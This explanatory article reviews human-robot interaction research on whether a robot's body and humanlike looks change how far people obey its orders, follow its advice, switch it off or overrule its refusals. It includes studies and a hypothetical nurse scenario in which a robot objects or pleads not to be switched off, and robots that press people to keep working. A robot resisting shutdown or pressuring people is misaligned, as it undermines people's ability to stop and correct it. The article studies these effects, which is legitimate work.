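# Whether a Robot's Body and Humanlike Appearance Change How Far People Obey, Stop or Overrule It

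## What the experiments vary and what they measure

Human-robot interaction, a field that combines engineering and psychology, studies how people behave towards robots. One practical question is how a robot's form might make it harder or easier to control. People who work beside a robot will sometimes have to stop it, switch it off, ignore its recommendation or repeat an instruction it has refused. They may find it more awkward to cut off a machine that has a face and stands an arm's length away than to cut off a metal box, or they may treat both as equipment.

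The question matters most where a robot has delegated authority, meaning authority that comes from a role an employer or experimenter gave it. In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021) expect robots to take such roles in education, search and rescue, military operations and healthcare, where a robot might make decisions about a trainee's results or a patient's medication. People who defer too easily to a robot in these roles will fail to stop its mistakes.

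### Presence, looks and behaviour

A robot's "form" covers several features that can vary separately. Physical presence means that the robot is in the same room as the person rather than on a screen. Human-likeness is how closely its appearance resembles a person's. Behaviour includes how it moves, where it looks, whether it takes turns in a conversation and how its voice sounds. A robot vacuum cleaner in the living room is physically present but barely resembles a person in looks or behaviour. A lifelike android on a video call looks human but isn't physically present, and a voice assistant can talk like a person without being physically present or looking human.

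To separate the effect of a robot's body from that of its humanlike appearance, researchers have to vary one and hold everything else constant, which is difficult. Haring and colleagues, who had robot coaches urge people to keep practising a task, gave a small humanoid and a converted vacuum cleaner the same synthetic voice and script. But robots with different shapes also differ in bulk and in how they turn towards a person. Researchers blur the distinction further when they cite each other. Haring and colleagues list an experiment by Chidambaram and colleagues under human-likeness, though it varied whether the robot used gaze, gesture and physical closeness or only its voice.

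A robot's humanlike design is also distinct from how people perceive it. Anthropomorphism is a person's attribution of human traits, such as feelings or intentions, to a robot. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) reserves that word for what the user perceives and uses "anthropomimesis" for the humanlike features that a developer designs in. People may attribute moods to a plain machine but not to a robot with a humanlike face. Researchers who change a robot's face therefore cannot tell whether anthropomorphism caused an effect unless they ask participants how they perceived the robot, which Haring and colleagues did not do.

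### The ABOT score and the usual robots

Researchers call a robot humanoid when it has a roughly human body plan, such as a head, torso and arms. Humanoid robots vary widely in appearance, so Elizabeth Phillips, Xuan Zhao, Daniel Ullman and Bertram Malle of Brown University built the Anthropomorphic Robot Database (ABOT), which scores a robot's appearance from 0 (not at all human-like) to 100 (more or less indistinguishable from a person). As Communications of the ACM reported, the team collected photographs of 200 robots and had 98 online workers rate how human-like each one looked. More than 1,000 others noted which of 18 features each robot had, such as eyes, eyebrows, hair, fingers, legs and wheels. An algorithm fitted to both sets of answers turns a list of features into a score. A robot with a head, face, nose and eyes scores 23.7, and adding eyebrows raises the score to 30.1.

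The table lists four robots that appear often in this research, plus an android for comparison. Pepper's score comes from Communications of the ACM, and the other scores come from Haring and colleagues.

| Robot | What a person sees | ABOT score |
|---|---|---|
| Modified Roomba | A disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner, with a printed shell over its controls and a webcam on top | 0.37 (an estimate) |
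| Baxter | A factory robot with two large arms and a screen for a face, about six feet tall | 27.3 |
| Pepper | A wheeled robot with a head, arms and a tablet on its chest, which shops use to help customers | 42.2 |
| Nao | A doll-sized robot on two legs, with two arms, three-fingered hands and a simplified face | 45.9 |
| Geminoid | An android double of its maker, Hiroshi Ishiguro | 92.6 |

Baxter is as tall as a man but has a much lower human-likeness score than the doll-sized Nao. The score doesn't account for size or movement because the raters saw photographs of the robots cut out against a white background. Tony Belpaeme, a roboticist at the University of Plymouth, raised both objections when the scale came out. SoftBank, which made Nao and Pepper, complained that hair and eyebrows are marks of androids, not of humanoids in general. A single score also doesn't show in what ways a robot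 resembles a person, and Malle (2018), in *What People See in a Robot*, argues for describing body, face and surface details such as skin and eyelashes separately.

As a result, the label "human-like" is used inconsistently. Haring and colleagues chose Nao for its high human-likeness relative to the Roomba. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) uses the same robot to represent medium human-likeness, between a Toyota household robot that scores 9.85 and Nadine, an android whose 96.95 is the highest score in the database. Researchers have few robots to choose from at the high end. *How the Degree of Anthropomorphism of Human-like Robots Affects Users' Perceptual and Emotional Processing* took 61 low-scoring robots from ABOT but only seven that scored 80 or more, and added 13 from the internet to make up for the shortage. So the "human-like" robot in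 an experiment may well be a Nao or something close to it.

*ABOT 2.0* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has since added 49 newer robots to the original 251 and switched to rating how far a robot's looks suggest that it can perceive and respond to people. This rating may be more relevant when a robot gives an order.

### Four ways to go along with a robot or against it

Compliance means doing what a robot asks or orders, as judged by what the person does and not by their answers to a questionnaire. Override means acting against the robot. Experimenters have studied four acts under these headings, each with its own kind of set-up:

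- obeying an order from the robot;
- rejecting its advice, where the failure to worry about is overtrust, meaning that a person follows a robot when the available evidence shows it is wrong or unreliable;
- switching it off, sometimes in the face of an objection, which is a robot's statement that it does not want something done to it;
- insisting after a refusal, when the robot has stated that it will not carry out an instruction, or has failed to do so on stated grounds.

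A result about whether people obey a robot's orders need not hold for whether they follow its advice, switch it off or overrule its refusal, because resisting the robot involves something different in each case. Someone who disobeys an order has to contradict whoever gave it, whereas a person can ignore bad advice without saying anything. When a person is about to switch a robot off, the robot has no command to enforce, so pity or doubt is more likely to hold the person back, if anything does. After a robot refuses an order, the person has already used their authority once and must decide whether the robot might be right. The same shape could even have opposite effects in different situations. A doll-sized robot may look helpless, for example, which could make it both harder to switch off and easier to disobey.

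### Milgram's obedience experiments

Several robot researchers copy a procedure that the psychologist Stanley Milgram (1963) described in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*. He told 40 men from in and around New Haven that the study was about memory and learning. A rigged draw made each of them the "teacher" and an accomplice the "learner", whom the experimenter strapped into a chair in the next room. For every wrong answer, the teacher had to give the learner a shock by pressing the next of 30 switches, marked from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall, and after 315 volts he fell silent. When a teacher balked, the experimenter worked through four prods, which are scripted lines that urge a participant to go on: "Please continue", "The experiment requires that you continue", "It is absolutely essential that you continue" and "You have no other choice,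 you must go on". If the teacher still refused, the session ended. Nobody stopped before 300 volts, and 26 of the 40 went to 450, often under extreme stress.

That 65 per cent figure depended on the experimental setup. Milgram ran 24 conditions, and Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) point out in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* that a clear majority went to the end in only some of them. When the learner was in the same room, the figure fell to 40 per cent, according to Scientific American. Many participants also doubted that the shocks were real, and Lönnqvist (2026) complains in *Manufacturing Pessimism* that the usual account largely omits this.

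Grzyb and Dolinski cite a comparison in which an average of 55 per cent of people completed the procedure when stopping meant a direct clash with the experimenter, but only 11 per cent did when it didn't. If people obey partly because they dread being rude to someone's face, that dread will make them more likely to obey a robot only if contradicting the robot feels rude.

Robot researchers have also softened the procedure. Haring and colleagues' four prods stop at "absolutely essential" and leave out the line about having no choice. This omission may matter little, since Grzyb and Dolinski note that the "no other choice" prod always led to refusal. The bigger change is that participants are told to practice more rather than to harm someone. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* (Götz, Mitschke and Eder, 2023) treats obedience as a special case of compliance,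 in which an authority demands something that the person thinks is wrong. By that definition, Haring and colleagues measured compliance but not obedience.

### How a study works

An experiment by Götz and colleagues involved no robot, but it shows clearly how such experiments work. The researchers told 45 volunteers that the study was about what destruction feels like. This was a cover story, a false account of the purpose that keeps people from guessing what is being measured. The volunteers ground up coffee beans in an electric grinder, then a paper crane, and then the experimenter handed them seven live beetles. (A hidden compartment kept the beetles safe.) The researchers randomly assigned 23 people to receive a plain instruction, with two firm prods if they objected, and 22 to be reminded that the decision was theirs. With the plain instruction, 22 of 23 people (96 per cent) went through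 with what they believed was killing the beetles, compared with 7 of 22 (32 per cent) with the reminder.

Random assignment tends to spread squeamish and bold people evenly across the groups, so the reminder is the likely cause of the gap. In a robot study, researchers give the groups different robots, or show one group a robot in the room and another the same robot on a screen, and try to keep everything else the same.

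Many robots cannot carry out their part of such a script on their own, so experimenters use the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person controls a robot that the participant believes is autonomous. This may make the robot seem more capable than it is. In *Towards Objective Evaluation of Socially-Situated Conversational Robots* (2023), judges guessed from one-minute pieces of dialogue whether a human or an autonomous system was controlling the robot, and they tended to label the hidden operators human more often than the autonomous system. Researchers may therefore attribute to a robot's body an effect that comes from the operator's conversational skill. Haring and colleagues avoided this by programming their robots to react to events in the task.

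The laboratory setting also makes people compliant. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* reports that only 27 of about 800 volunteers (3.3 per cent) disobeyed the experimenter's orders. If most participants do what a robot tells them, they may be deferring to the university running the experiment. The difference in compliance between groups is therefore better evidence about the robot than the raw rate.

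Opinions are a poor substitute for behaviour here. When Milgram described his set-up to 14 psychology students, they predicted that on average 1.2 per cent of people would go to the end, far fewer than did. Surveys about whether people would obey a robot deserve the same suspicion, though ratings of how alive or trustworthy a robot seemed can help explain what people did. Behavioural measures include how long a person keeps working, whether they take the advice, how many prods they need, and how long they hesitate. Hesitation time is the delay between a person being told or given the chance to act against a robot and first trying to do so. Researchers dispute whether it measures reluctance.

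Finer measures can detect differences that recording only whether a participant refused would miss. Grzyb and Dolinski cut Milgram's procedure to ten switches and compared participants who only tested the learner with others who had taught him first. Four of 40 refused to finish in the testing group and 9 of 40 in the teaching group, a difference that chance could easily produce. But the experimenter had to prod the teaching group more often, and that difference was harder to attribute to chance.

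### Effect size and the 95% interval

Studies use different units, such as minutes, images or points, so researchers convert their results to an effect size called d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. Suppose people keep working for an average of 12 minutes when a humanoid asks them to and 10 minutes when a box on wheels does, with a typical spread of 4 minutes within each group. Then d = (12 − 10) / 4 = 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Differences in how humanlike robots look can be far larger. In a survey for *Preschoolers' anthropomorphizing of robots*, 23 students rated pictures of Nao and of Dash, a round, one-eyed rolling robot, and the average ratings for human-likeness differed by roughly 2.5 times the typical spread.

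A d from a small experiment is a rough estimate, and the 95% interval shows how rough. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. With 20 people in each group, the invented d of 0.5 has an interval from about −0.1 to 1.1, which includes both a very large effect and no effect. With 200 in each group, the interval narrows to about 0.3 to 0.7. When the interval includes zero, researchers call the difference not statistically significant. With groups of 20, such a result could mean that the two robots affect people equally or that the experiment was too small to detect a difference.

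## Four views of whether a robot's form matters

Researchers disagree about whether changing a robot's form would change how people respond to its orders, advice, objections and refusals. Some expect people to defer more to a robot that looks human. Others think the robot's physical presence matters more, or its job and behavior. There are also reasons to expect that a humanlike appearance sometimes makes people less compliant. Researchers often combine these views. Haring and colleagues, for instance, predicted that people would comply most with a humanlike coach that was physically present, and least with a machine-like coach on a screen.

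### Human-likeness makes a robot harder to defy

This view grew out of research on ordinary computers. In the 1990s, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass of Stanford University proposed the media equation, short for "media equal real life". They held that people's dealings with computers and television are "fundamentally social and natural, just like interactions in real life". In the best-known demonstration, people were polite to a desktop computer they had worked with, rating its performance more favorably when they gave the rating on that computer than when they gave it on a different one.

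In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) explain why people respond socially to machines. A few cues, such as using language, responding to the user and doing a job that people usually do, are enough to trigger habits people learned from dealing with one another. These cues also draw attention away from the fact that a computer has no feelings. Reeves and Nass's evolutionary explanation is that for thousands of years only humans showed rich social behaviour, so the brain never had to learn to tell real social cues from imitations.

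A robot with a head and arms offers more of these cues than a desktop computer, so people's dread of being rude to someone's face should partly extend to it. Switching a robot off has no exact equivalent in human conversation. Horstmann and colleagues point out that the nearest human equivalents are killing someone and putting someone to sleep. They therefore expect people to hesitate, especially if the robot objects, because an objection suggests that the robot has a will of its own and acting against someone's will feels wrong.

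But the media equation doesn't by itself imply that people will comply more with a more humanlike robot. If a few cues are enough to trigger social responses, people may comply with a converted vacuum cleaner that talks as much as with a robot that has a face and arms. Appearance matters only if people's social responses keep growing as the robot becomes more humanlike.

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On Seeing Human*, offer a reason why they might. They ask when people attribute human traits to nonhuman things and when they don't, and their theory has three factors:

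- *Elicited agent knowledge* is what a person knows about humans, which they apply to a thing when it comes readily to mind and seems to fit.
- *Effectance motivation* is the wish to explain and predict what a thing will do. People are more likely to reach for human explanations when its behaviour is hard to predict.
- *Sociality motivation* is the desire for company, which leads people to look for social connections and sometimes to invent them.

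A robot's appearance matters mainly through the first factor. Crowell and colleagues (2019) explain in *Anthropomorphism of Robots* that humanlike looks and movement should make it easier to apply knowledge about people to a robot. Small touches may be enough. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, a plain-language account of the theory, gives eyes and a voice as examples. The two motivations depend on the person and the situation, so the same Nao robot might seem like a companion to someone lonely and a gadget to the engineer who programs it.

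Waytz, Epley and Cacioppo (2010) argue in *Social Cognition Unbound* that seeing an agent as humanlike affects whether people treat it as capable of social influence, accountable for its actions and worthy of moral care. Greater social influence should make people more willing to follow a robot's orders and advice. If they also think it deserves moral care, they should find it harder to switch it off.

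Supporters of this view disagree about whether anthropomorphism plays any role. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, argue that it can't explain their findings, because people follow social habits without thinking and know that a computer isn't a person. The disagreement affects how researchers should interpret questionnaires about a robot's feelings. If Epley and his colleagues are right, the participants who attribute the most feelings to a robot should also be the most reluctant to defy it. On Nass and Moon's account, someone might obey a robot while sincerely denying that it has any feelings, so the ratings would reveal little.

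The media equation may also be weakening. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the original politeness study and found that people no longer treat desktop computers as if they were human. (CASA, short for "computers are social actors", is the research programme Nass led.) She suggests that the theory may hold only for emergent technology. That could still include robots, since many people have never dealt with one, although *One size fits all?* (2026) questions whether robots still count as emergent now that they work in homes and in care for the elderly. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026) describes a proposed revision of the theory in which people who deal with machines often enough develop separate habits for them. In that case, a robot's face would affect a first-time visitor more than someone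 who had worked beside the robot for two years.

A more humanlike shape also may not lead people to anthropomorphize a robot more. Crowell and colleagues expected people to attribute more human traits to a Nao than to a wheeled robot with a much less human shape, but they found the reverse on one of their measures. They suspect the Nao's small size made it seem like a toy.

### A robot in the room creates more pressure than one on a screen

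Researchers who stress physical presence think it matters more than humanlike features such as eyebrows or fingers. A robot standing beside the desk can move closer, and it is harder to ignore than a screen, which a person can mute or turn away from.

Cory Kidd and Cynthia Breazeal made an early case for presence in *Effect of a Robot on User Perceptions*. They argued that a robot must be credible to people who rely on it for information, and they expected its presence or closeness to affect its credibility. In *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots*, Deng, Mutlu and Matarić (2019) describe how a body could have this effect by giving the robot extra channels of communication, including distance, gaze and gesture. A robot can move closer as it gives an order, point at the work to be done and keep looking at the person until they respond.

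People may also feel that a robot in the room is watching them. Haring and colleagues cite a study in which participants rated a physically present robot as more watchful of them than a version without a body. They compare this to Milgram's obedience research, where people complied more with requests made at close range. If closeness works the same way for robots, a machinelike robot in the room should get more compliance than a lifelike android on a video call.

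*The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015) separates the effect of having a body from the effect of being present by surveying experiments with three kinds of set-up: a robot in the room, the same robot on a screen, and a virtual agent, which is a computer-generated character with no physical body, on a screen. Comparing the robot in the room with the robot on a screen tests presence, because the robot is the same in both cases. Comparing the robot on a screen with the virtual agent tests whether having a body matters when neither is present. Li found that people responded no differently to the robot and the virtual agent when both were on a screen, and concluded that people respond to physical presence rather than to having a body.

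The case for presence is weaker if the robot doesn't use its body to communicate. A robot that stands still and looks at the wall puts little pressure on anyone in the room. If most of the pressure comes from gaze and gesture, then much of the effect comes from behaviour, and a face on a screen can also look at people and nod. The extra attention people pay to a physically present robot may make them quicker to obey it, but it may also make them quicker to notice its mistakes.

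### Role and conduct matter more than form

Drivers stop at a red light even though it has no face and can't move. They stop because the law requires it, because the light usually signals correctly when it's safe to go, and because they know exactly what it means. People could comply with robots for similar reasons. On this view, people care about who gave the robot its authority, how reliable it has been and what it says, and they would respond in much the same way if the same system had a different body.

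Delegated authority is one such reason. An employee who ignores a robot that the manager has put in charge of safety checks may have to answer to the manager, whatever the robot looks like. In *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, McClurg and Wagner (2025) cite a study by Hou and colleagues in which people who worked with both a human and a robot were influenced more by whichever had authority. But McClurg and Wagner call the evidence on authority mixed, since Saunderson and Nejat found that people complied more with a robot that did not act as an authority. Jois and Wagner also found that people may not accept that a robot has the authority to punish them.

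A good track record gives people a reason to follow a robot even when it has no official authority. *Interactions with Pseudo Sapiens*, a thesis from Lund University, found that people may base their trust in an artificial agent more on how well it performs than on whether it looks or behaves like a human. People may also defer to a robot before they have seen it work. Haring and colleagues expect people to leave some judgements to robots because people assume robots have better memories and more computing power than humans.

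The robot's words and tone, which an engineer can change without altering its body, could matter too. McClurg and Wagner list studies in which people complied more when a robot used coercive language than when it offered a reward, and more when it appealed to emotion than to logic. Goetz and colleagues found that compliance rose when the robot's tone matched the seriousness of the task.

Behaviour also affects whether people see a robot as humanlike. *Selfhood-attribution in a social context* (2025) reports that people anthropomorphise even small vehicle-like robots when the robots move in ways that suggest helpfulness or sensitivity to others. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* (Phillips and de Visser, 2026) describes how people form a first impression from a robot's design and then revise it as they watch the robot act. A humanlike face might therefore matter a good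 deal in the first ten minutes and very little after a month. Most laboratory sessions are short, so they might not show this change.

This view is compatible with the media equation. If people obeyed a box on wheels because it spoke politely and they didn't want to be rude to it, Reeves and Nass would be right that people apply social rules to machines, but that wouldn't support the idea that a robot has to look human. The real disagreement is over whether a humanlike appearance adds anything when two robots have the same role, track record and script.

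This view's weakness is that it covers so much. An employer can give authority to a robot that makes frequent mistakes, and a reliable robot can be rude. Saying that role and conduct decide the matter doesn't settle whether people would follow an unreliable robot with official authority over a reliable one without it.

### Human-likeness can make people less compliant

Three separate arguments support this view, and a person can accept one of them without the others.

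One view is that people think machines are more objective than humans. They often assume that a machine applies the same procedure to every case and has no moods or favourites. The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar calls this assumption the machine heuristic. Phillips and de Visser list orderliness, efficiency, rigidity and uniformity among the traits people consider typical of machines. Few patients argue with the number on a blood pressure monitor, but they might treat the same number more as an opinion if a robot with an expressive face announced it. The argument works best for questions with a correct answer that a machine could calculate, since rigidity is a reason to prefer a human when someone wants an exception to a rule.

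Another argument draws on psychological reactance, a theory that Jack Brehm proposed in 1966. When people feel that someone is threatening a freedom they believe they have, they want to restore it. They may refuse a request that they would otherwise have granted, or do the opposite of what was asked. A humanlike robot that keeps insisting may seem to be trying to control people in a way that a locked door does not. Horstmann and colleagues cite related evidence that people rate socially interactive robots as more autonomous and less predictable, and therefore as more intrusive. Reactance depends on people feeling free to begin with, so a soldier who expects to take orders might react less strongly than a shopper.

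The last argument is that people may judge a humanlike robot's mistakes as they would a person's, since Waytz and colleagues link human-likeness to accountability. If a humanlike robot gives bad directions, people may think it careless or even dishonest and stop listening to it on other subjects too, whereas with a plain machine they may look for a faulty sensor. This argument is less secure than the other two because the effect could also run the other way. People know that colleagues make mistakes and often forgive them, but someone who expects a machine to be right every time may give up on it after a single error.

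### How human-likeness could both help and hurt

A humanlike appearance may increase compliance in one situation and reduce it in another. Of the effects that Waytz and colleagues describe, social influence and moral care should make people more likely to comply with a robot, while accountability can make them less likely to. *Beyond the Machine* (2026) similarly argues that humanlike voices and faces in artificial intelligence more broadly prompt people to infer how trustworthy an AI is and whether it has moral agency, and that these inferences lead them to see both opportunities and threats.

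A robot's humanlike appearance might make the same person more compliant with one request, less compliant with another and more reluctant to switch the robot off. Suppose a nurse works with a humanlike robot. In the morning it asks her to go through a checklist again, and she does because refusing would feel rude. Later it recommends a dose that she thinks is too high. She wants to know whether the dose is correct, and the robot's face gives her no reason to think it is. When the robot repeats the recommendation more firmly, she feels pushed and becomes more resistant. At the end of the shift she goes to switch it off, the robot asks her not to, and she hesitates for longer than she would have with a metal box.

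A theory this flexible could explain almost any result after the fact. To test it, researchers would have to say in advance which effect they expect. Human-likeness should make people more compliant when going against the robot would seem rude or cruel. It should make them less compliant when they can check the robot's claim, feel it is pushing them, or have seen it fail.

Some experiments are likely to trigger both effects. A robot that keeps urging someone to continue a boring task makes it awkward to stop, but its insistence may also provoke resistance. If the two effects were roughly equal, a humanlike robot and a machine-like one would get about the same average compliance, and researchers could wrongly conclude that appearance affects no one.

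### What each view predicts

The table applies the four views to five situations. Some predictions come from Haring and colleagues and Horstmann and colleagues, as credited above. Many of the other entries are inferences from the mechanisms already described, and the ones about refusals are the most speculative.

| Situation | Human-likeness raises compliance | Physical presence matters most | Role and conduct decide | Human-likeness can lower compliance |
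|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot gives an order | People obey a humanlike robot more than a machine-like one | People obey a robot in the room more than one on a screen, whatever it looks like | People obey a robot if someone they answer to has put it in charge | People resist a humanlike robot more, especially if it insists |
| The robot appears on a screen | It keeps most of its influence if it still looks human | It loses influence, however human it looks | It keeps its influence if its role, track record and words stay the same | A humanlike robot seems less pushy, so people resist it less |
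| The robot gives wrong advice | People follow a humanlike robot's mistake more often | People follow the mistake more often if the robot is in the room | People follow the mistake if the robot has been reliable or has an expert role | People reject a humanlike robot's mistake sooner and trust the robot less afterwards |
| The robot objects to being switched off | People hesitate longer if the robot looks human | People hesitate longer if the robot is in the room | People respond to what the robot says and how it behaved earlier | People may see a humanlike robot's plea as pressure and switch it off sooner |
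| The robot refuses an instruction | People give way sooner to a humanlike robot | People find it harder to insist if the robot is in the room | People give way if the robot's reasons are good or its role allows it to refuse | People see defiance in a humanlike robot's refusal and a safety limit in a machine's, so they insist more with the humanlike robot |

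## Orders to keep working from a humanoid, a machine-like robot and a person

Researchers in Canada and the United States have tested whether looking human makes a robot harder to defy by having robots urge people who tried to stop a dull job to continue. Participants did no more work for humanoids than for machine-like robots, such as a disc on wheels. A Polish group has compared a humanoid with a person. Many participants in these studies did what the robots asked, though usually fewer than did so for a person.

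### Renaming files for 80 minutes

Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, asked volunteers at the University of Manitoba to change file extensions from .jpg to .png by hand. The researchers said they needed the examples for a machine-learning system. The files came in batches of 10, 50, 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000, and participants didn't know how many batches to expect. They heard twice and read once that they could leave as soon as they felt they had supplied enough data. Two of the researchers, James Young and Derek Cormier, describe the procedure in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014).

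Half of the participants worked under a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat, and the other half under a Nao robot that sat on a desk and spoke in a childlike voice. When a participant tried to quit, the actor or the robot responded with a prod, starting with "Please continue. We need more data." If the participant kept insisting, the prods escalated to "The experiment requires that you continue." If the participant went back to work and later tried to quit again, the prods started over from the mildest. The session ended after 80 minutes or, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, after five objections.

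When the actor was in charge, 86 per cent of participants renamed files for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46 per cent when the Nao was in charge. Participants argued with the robot, proposed compromises and tried to change its mind, and many then carried on working. Young and Cormier had expected people to more or less ignore it. Some participants said afterwards that they had kept going even though they thought the robot might be broken.

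The actor and the Nao differed in many ways, so the gap of 40 percentage points doesn't isolate the effect of looking human. The actor was an adult of normal height, with an adult's voice and a lab coat. He could also argue better than the Nao, whose hidden operator gave it less varied replies. The researchers warned participants that the robot needed "thinking time", during which a light on its chest blinked. People may find it easier to walk away from an opponent that pauses before every answer. *Placing robots in positions of authority* (2013), a technical report on the same experiment, concludes only that people were less obedient to "our particular robot" than to a human.

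The Manitoba group then varied the robot's body and whether it seemed to act by itself or under remote control (Geiskkovitch, Seo and Young, 2015, *Autonomy, Embodiment, and Obedience to Robots*). They compared the Nao with a disc-shaped robot like a Roomba and a machine resembling a computer server, which had lights and made sounds. Neither change had a detectable effect on obedience. *Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) reports the whole series and reaches the same conclusion. The share of participants who obeyed to the end was 46 per cent for the Nao, 38 per cent for the disc and 50 per cent for the server, compared with 86 per cent for the person.

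People obeyed the server slightly more than the Nao, the opposite of what the human-likeness view predicts, but the groups were too small to show much. The 2015 comparison had 32 participants, or about ten for each body if the researchers divided them evenly. If both robots were equally hard to refuse, two groups of ten would still differ by at least 30 percentage points about one time in four. The comparison could also easily miss a real difference of that size. The figures for the Nao and the person match those from 2013, so they probably come from the same participants and are not a second confirmation.

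Geiskkovitch and her co-authors suggest that obedience may be more closely related to a robot's perceived authority than to its body. This is plausible, but a correlation doesn't show which causes the other. People may see the robot as being in charge because they have just spent 80 minutes renaming files for it.

### Extra practice on radar images

Haring and colleagues timed how long people kept working after they first tried to stop, with 60 civilians at a university in the American Midwest and then with 91 cadets at the US Air Force Academy. This measure is finer than counting how many people last 80 minutes, which treats someone who quits after 75 minutes the same as someone who leaves after ten.

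Participants searched for hostile vehicles in blurry radar images, each of which contained up to four among similar-looking decoys. People typically need several hundred attempts to master the task. Participants believed they would practise until they felt ready and then take a test with a pass mark of 850 points. A coach called Alex announced how many vehicles they had found in each image. After every 25 images, the computer displayed a made-up score that was always slightly above the pass mark. Many participants had therefore seen some evidence that they were ready by the time they tried to move on to the test.

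The coach still told participants to keep practising, even acknowledging in the last of its four prods that their performance was sufficient. The practice ended after a fifth attempt to move on, and the experimenter came in and revealed that there was no test. Compliance time ran from the first attempt to the fifth, so someone who pressed the button five times in quick succession would score close to zero. Two civilians, both coached by the Roomba, scored zero.

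Before that first attempt, the civilians practised for about nine minutes on average and got through 23 images, with no significant difference between coaches. The cadets' figures were similar. The table gives the average extra work people did afterwards.

| Coach | Civilians: extra time | Civilians: extra images | Cadets: extra time | Cadets: extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1,292 s | 86 | 1,656 s | 121 |
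| Nao | 574 s | 28 | 527 s | 29 |
| Modified Roomba | 588 s | 32 | 685 s | 42 |
| Baxter | not used | not used | 469 s | 33 |

Civilians spent more than twice as much extra time working for a person as for either robot. The effect size for the person's advantage over the Nao was 1.38 among civilians and 2.21 among cadets, both far above the conventional threshold for a large effect. Baxter, despite its size, got the least extra time, but none of the differences between robots in extra time or extra images was statistically significant.

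The cadets' human coach was a fourth-year cadet, and most participants were first-years, so her rank may have added to her influence. Military training didn't seem to make people obey the robots more. The cadets worked for the robots for an average of 561 seconds and the civilians for 581, although Haring and colleagues had expected people used to a chain of command to comply more. They didn't test the difference formally because the two experiments weren't identical.

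People who gave in to a robot kept making an effort at the task. They found the vehicles as accurately in the extra period with a robot coach as with a human one, and the cadets spent longer on each image with the Nao (18.5 seconds) than with the person (14.1 seconds). Some may have stayed because they wanted to do well on the test and the coach's objection made them doubt they were ready. Participants in the Manitoba experiment had no such reason to keep renaming files. The radar task therefore measures willingness to take advice as well as obedience to an order.

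On personality questionnaires, agreeableness, or caring about getting along with others, was only weakly related to how long participants obeyed a robot. The correlation was 0.16 among civilians and −0.19 among cadets, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This gives little support to the idea that people kept going to avoid friction with the robot. Conscientiousness had a correlation of 0.37 with time spent complying among civilians, which suggested that a work ethic mattered more than politeness. The correlation was only 0.03 among cadets, so that explanation remains a guess.

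For half of the civilians, the coach was in the next room and appeared live on a monitor. Participants complied for an average of 936 seconds when the coach was beside them and 700 seconds when it was on the screen. If presence made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 5.4 per cent of the time (p = 0.054), just above the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance. Adjusting for how long each person had practised before trying to stop lowered the figure to 4.7 per cent. The two results are practically the same, although only the second counts as significant. The 95% interval for the unadjusted gap runs from about zero to eight minutes, so presence could have had a substantial effect or hardly any.

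Physical presence had no significant effect on the number of images people examined. The two averages also include participants with a human coach, so they don't isolate the effect of having a robot in the room.

### How large an effect the radar task could have missed

Haring and colleagues conclude that human-likeness doesn't seem to affect compliance, but their experiments may have been too small to detect a modest effect. The paper reports each group's average and its standard error, which is how far an average from a sample of that size typically falls from the true value, so readers can calculate how large an advantage for the humanoid would still fit the data.

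Start by subtracting the Roomba's average from the Nao's in each experiment. A negative result means that people worked longer for the Roomba. To get the standard error of the difference, square the two standard errors, add them and take the square root:

- Civilians: 574.5 − 587.5 = −13 seconds, with a standard error of √(106.9² + 86.6²) ≈ 138.
- Cadets: 527.5 − 684.9 ≈ −157 seconds, with a standard error of √(84.4² + 79.9²) ≈ 116.

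The cadets' result is more precise, so it should count for more. The standard method weights each difference by 1 divided by its squared standard error, which gives the civilians a share of 0.416 and the cadets 0.584. The combined difference is then 0.416 × (−13) + 0.584 × (−157) ≈ −97 seconds. Its standard error is 1 / √(1/138² + 1/116²) ≈ 89 seconds, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction:

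−97 ± (1.96 × 89) ≈ −271 to +77 seconds

The best estimate is that people worked about a minute and a half less for the Nao than for the Roomba. The data are also compatible with people working four and a half minutes longer for the Roomba, or about a minute and a quarter (77 seconds) longer for the Nao. The typical spread within these groups was about 420 seconds, so even a 77-second advantage for the Nao would have an effect size of only 0.18, just under the conventional threshold for a small effect. By comparison, the civilians worked 718 seconds longer for a person than for the Nao. The Nao is therefore unlikely to have a large advantage over the Roomba in this task, but it could have a small one.

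The same calculation for the number of images gives about nine fewer with the Nao, with an interval from 18 fewer to one more. This isn't independent evidence, since the same people produced it in the same sessions, but it limits any humanoid advantage even further. The results for Baxter don't suggest a humanoid advantage either, since the cadets worked about 216 seconds less for it than for the Roomba, with an interval from 440 seconds less to 8 seconds more.

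Combining the experiments assumes that the true difference between the Nao and the Roomba was the same for both sets of participants, although half of the civilians saw their coach only on a screen. Haring and colleagues also excluded seven civilians who didn't finish within the hour, and the people who comply longest are the most likely to run out of time. If more of those seven had the Nao than the Roomba, the exclusions would have hidden part of any advantage the Nao had.

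The robots were also more alike than their shapes suggest. The Nao and the Roomba shared a voice and a script, and when the Nao turned its head to the screen and back, the Roomba turned its whole body to point its camera the same way. Under the media equation, those cues may have been enough to make people respond to both robots socially. The experiments therefore show that changing the body made little difference once both robots talked and behaved alike, but they can't show that people treated the robots as mere equipment.

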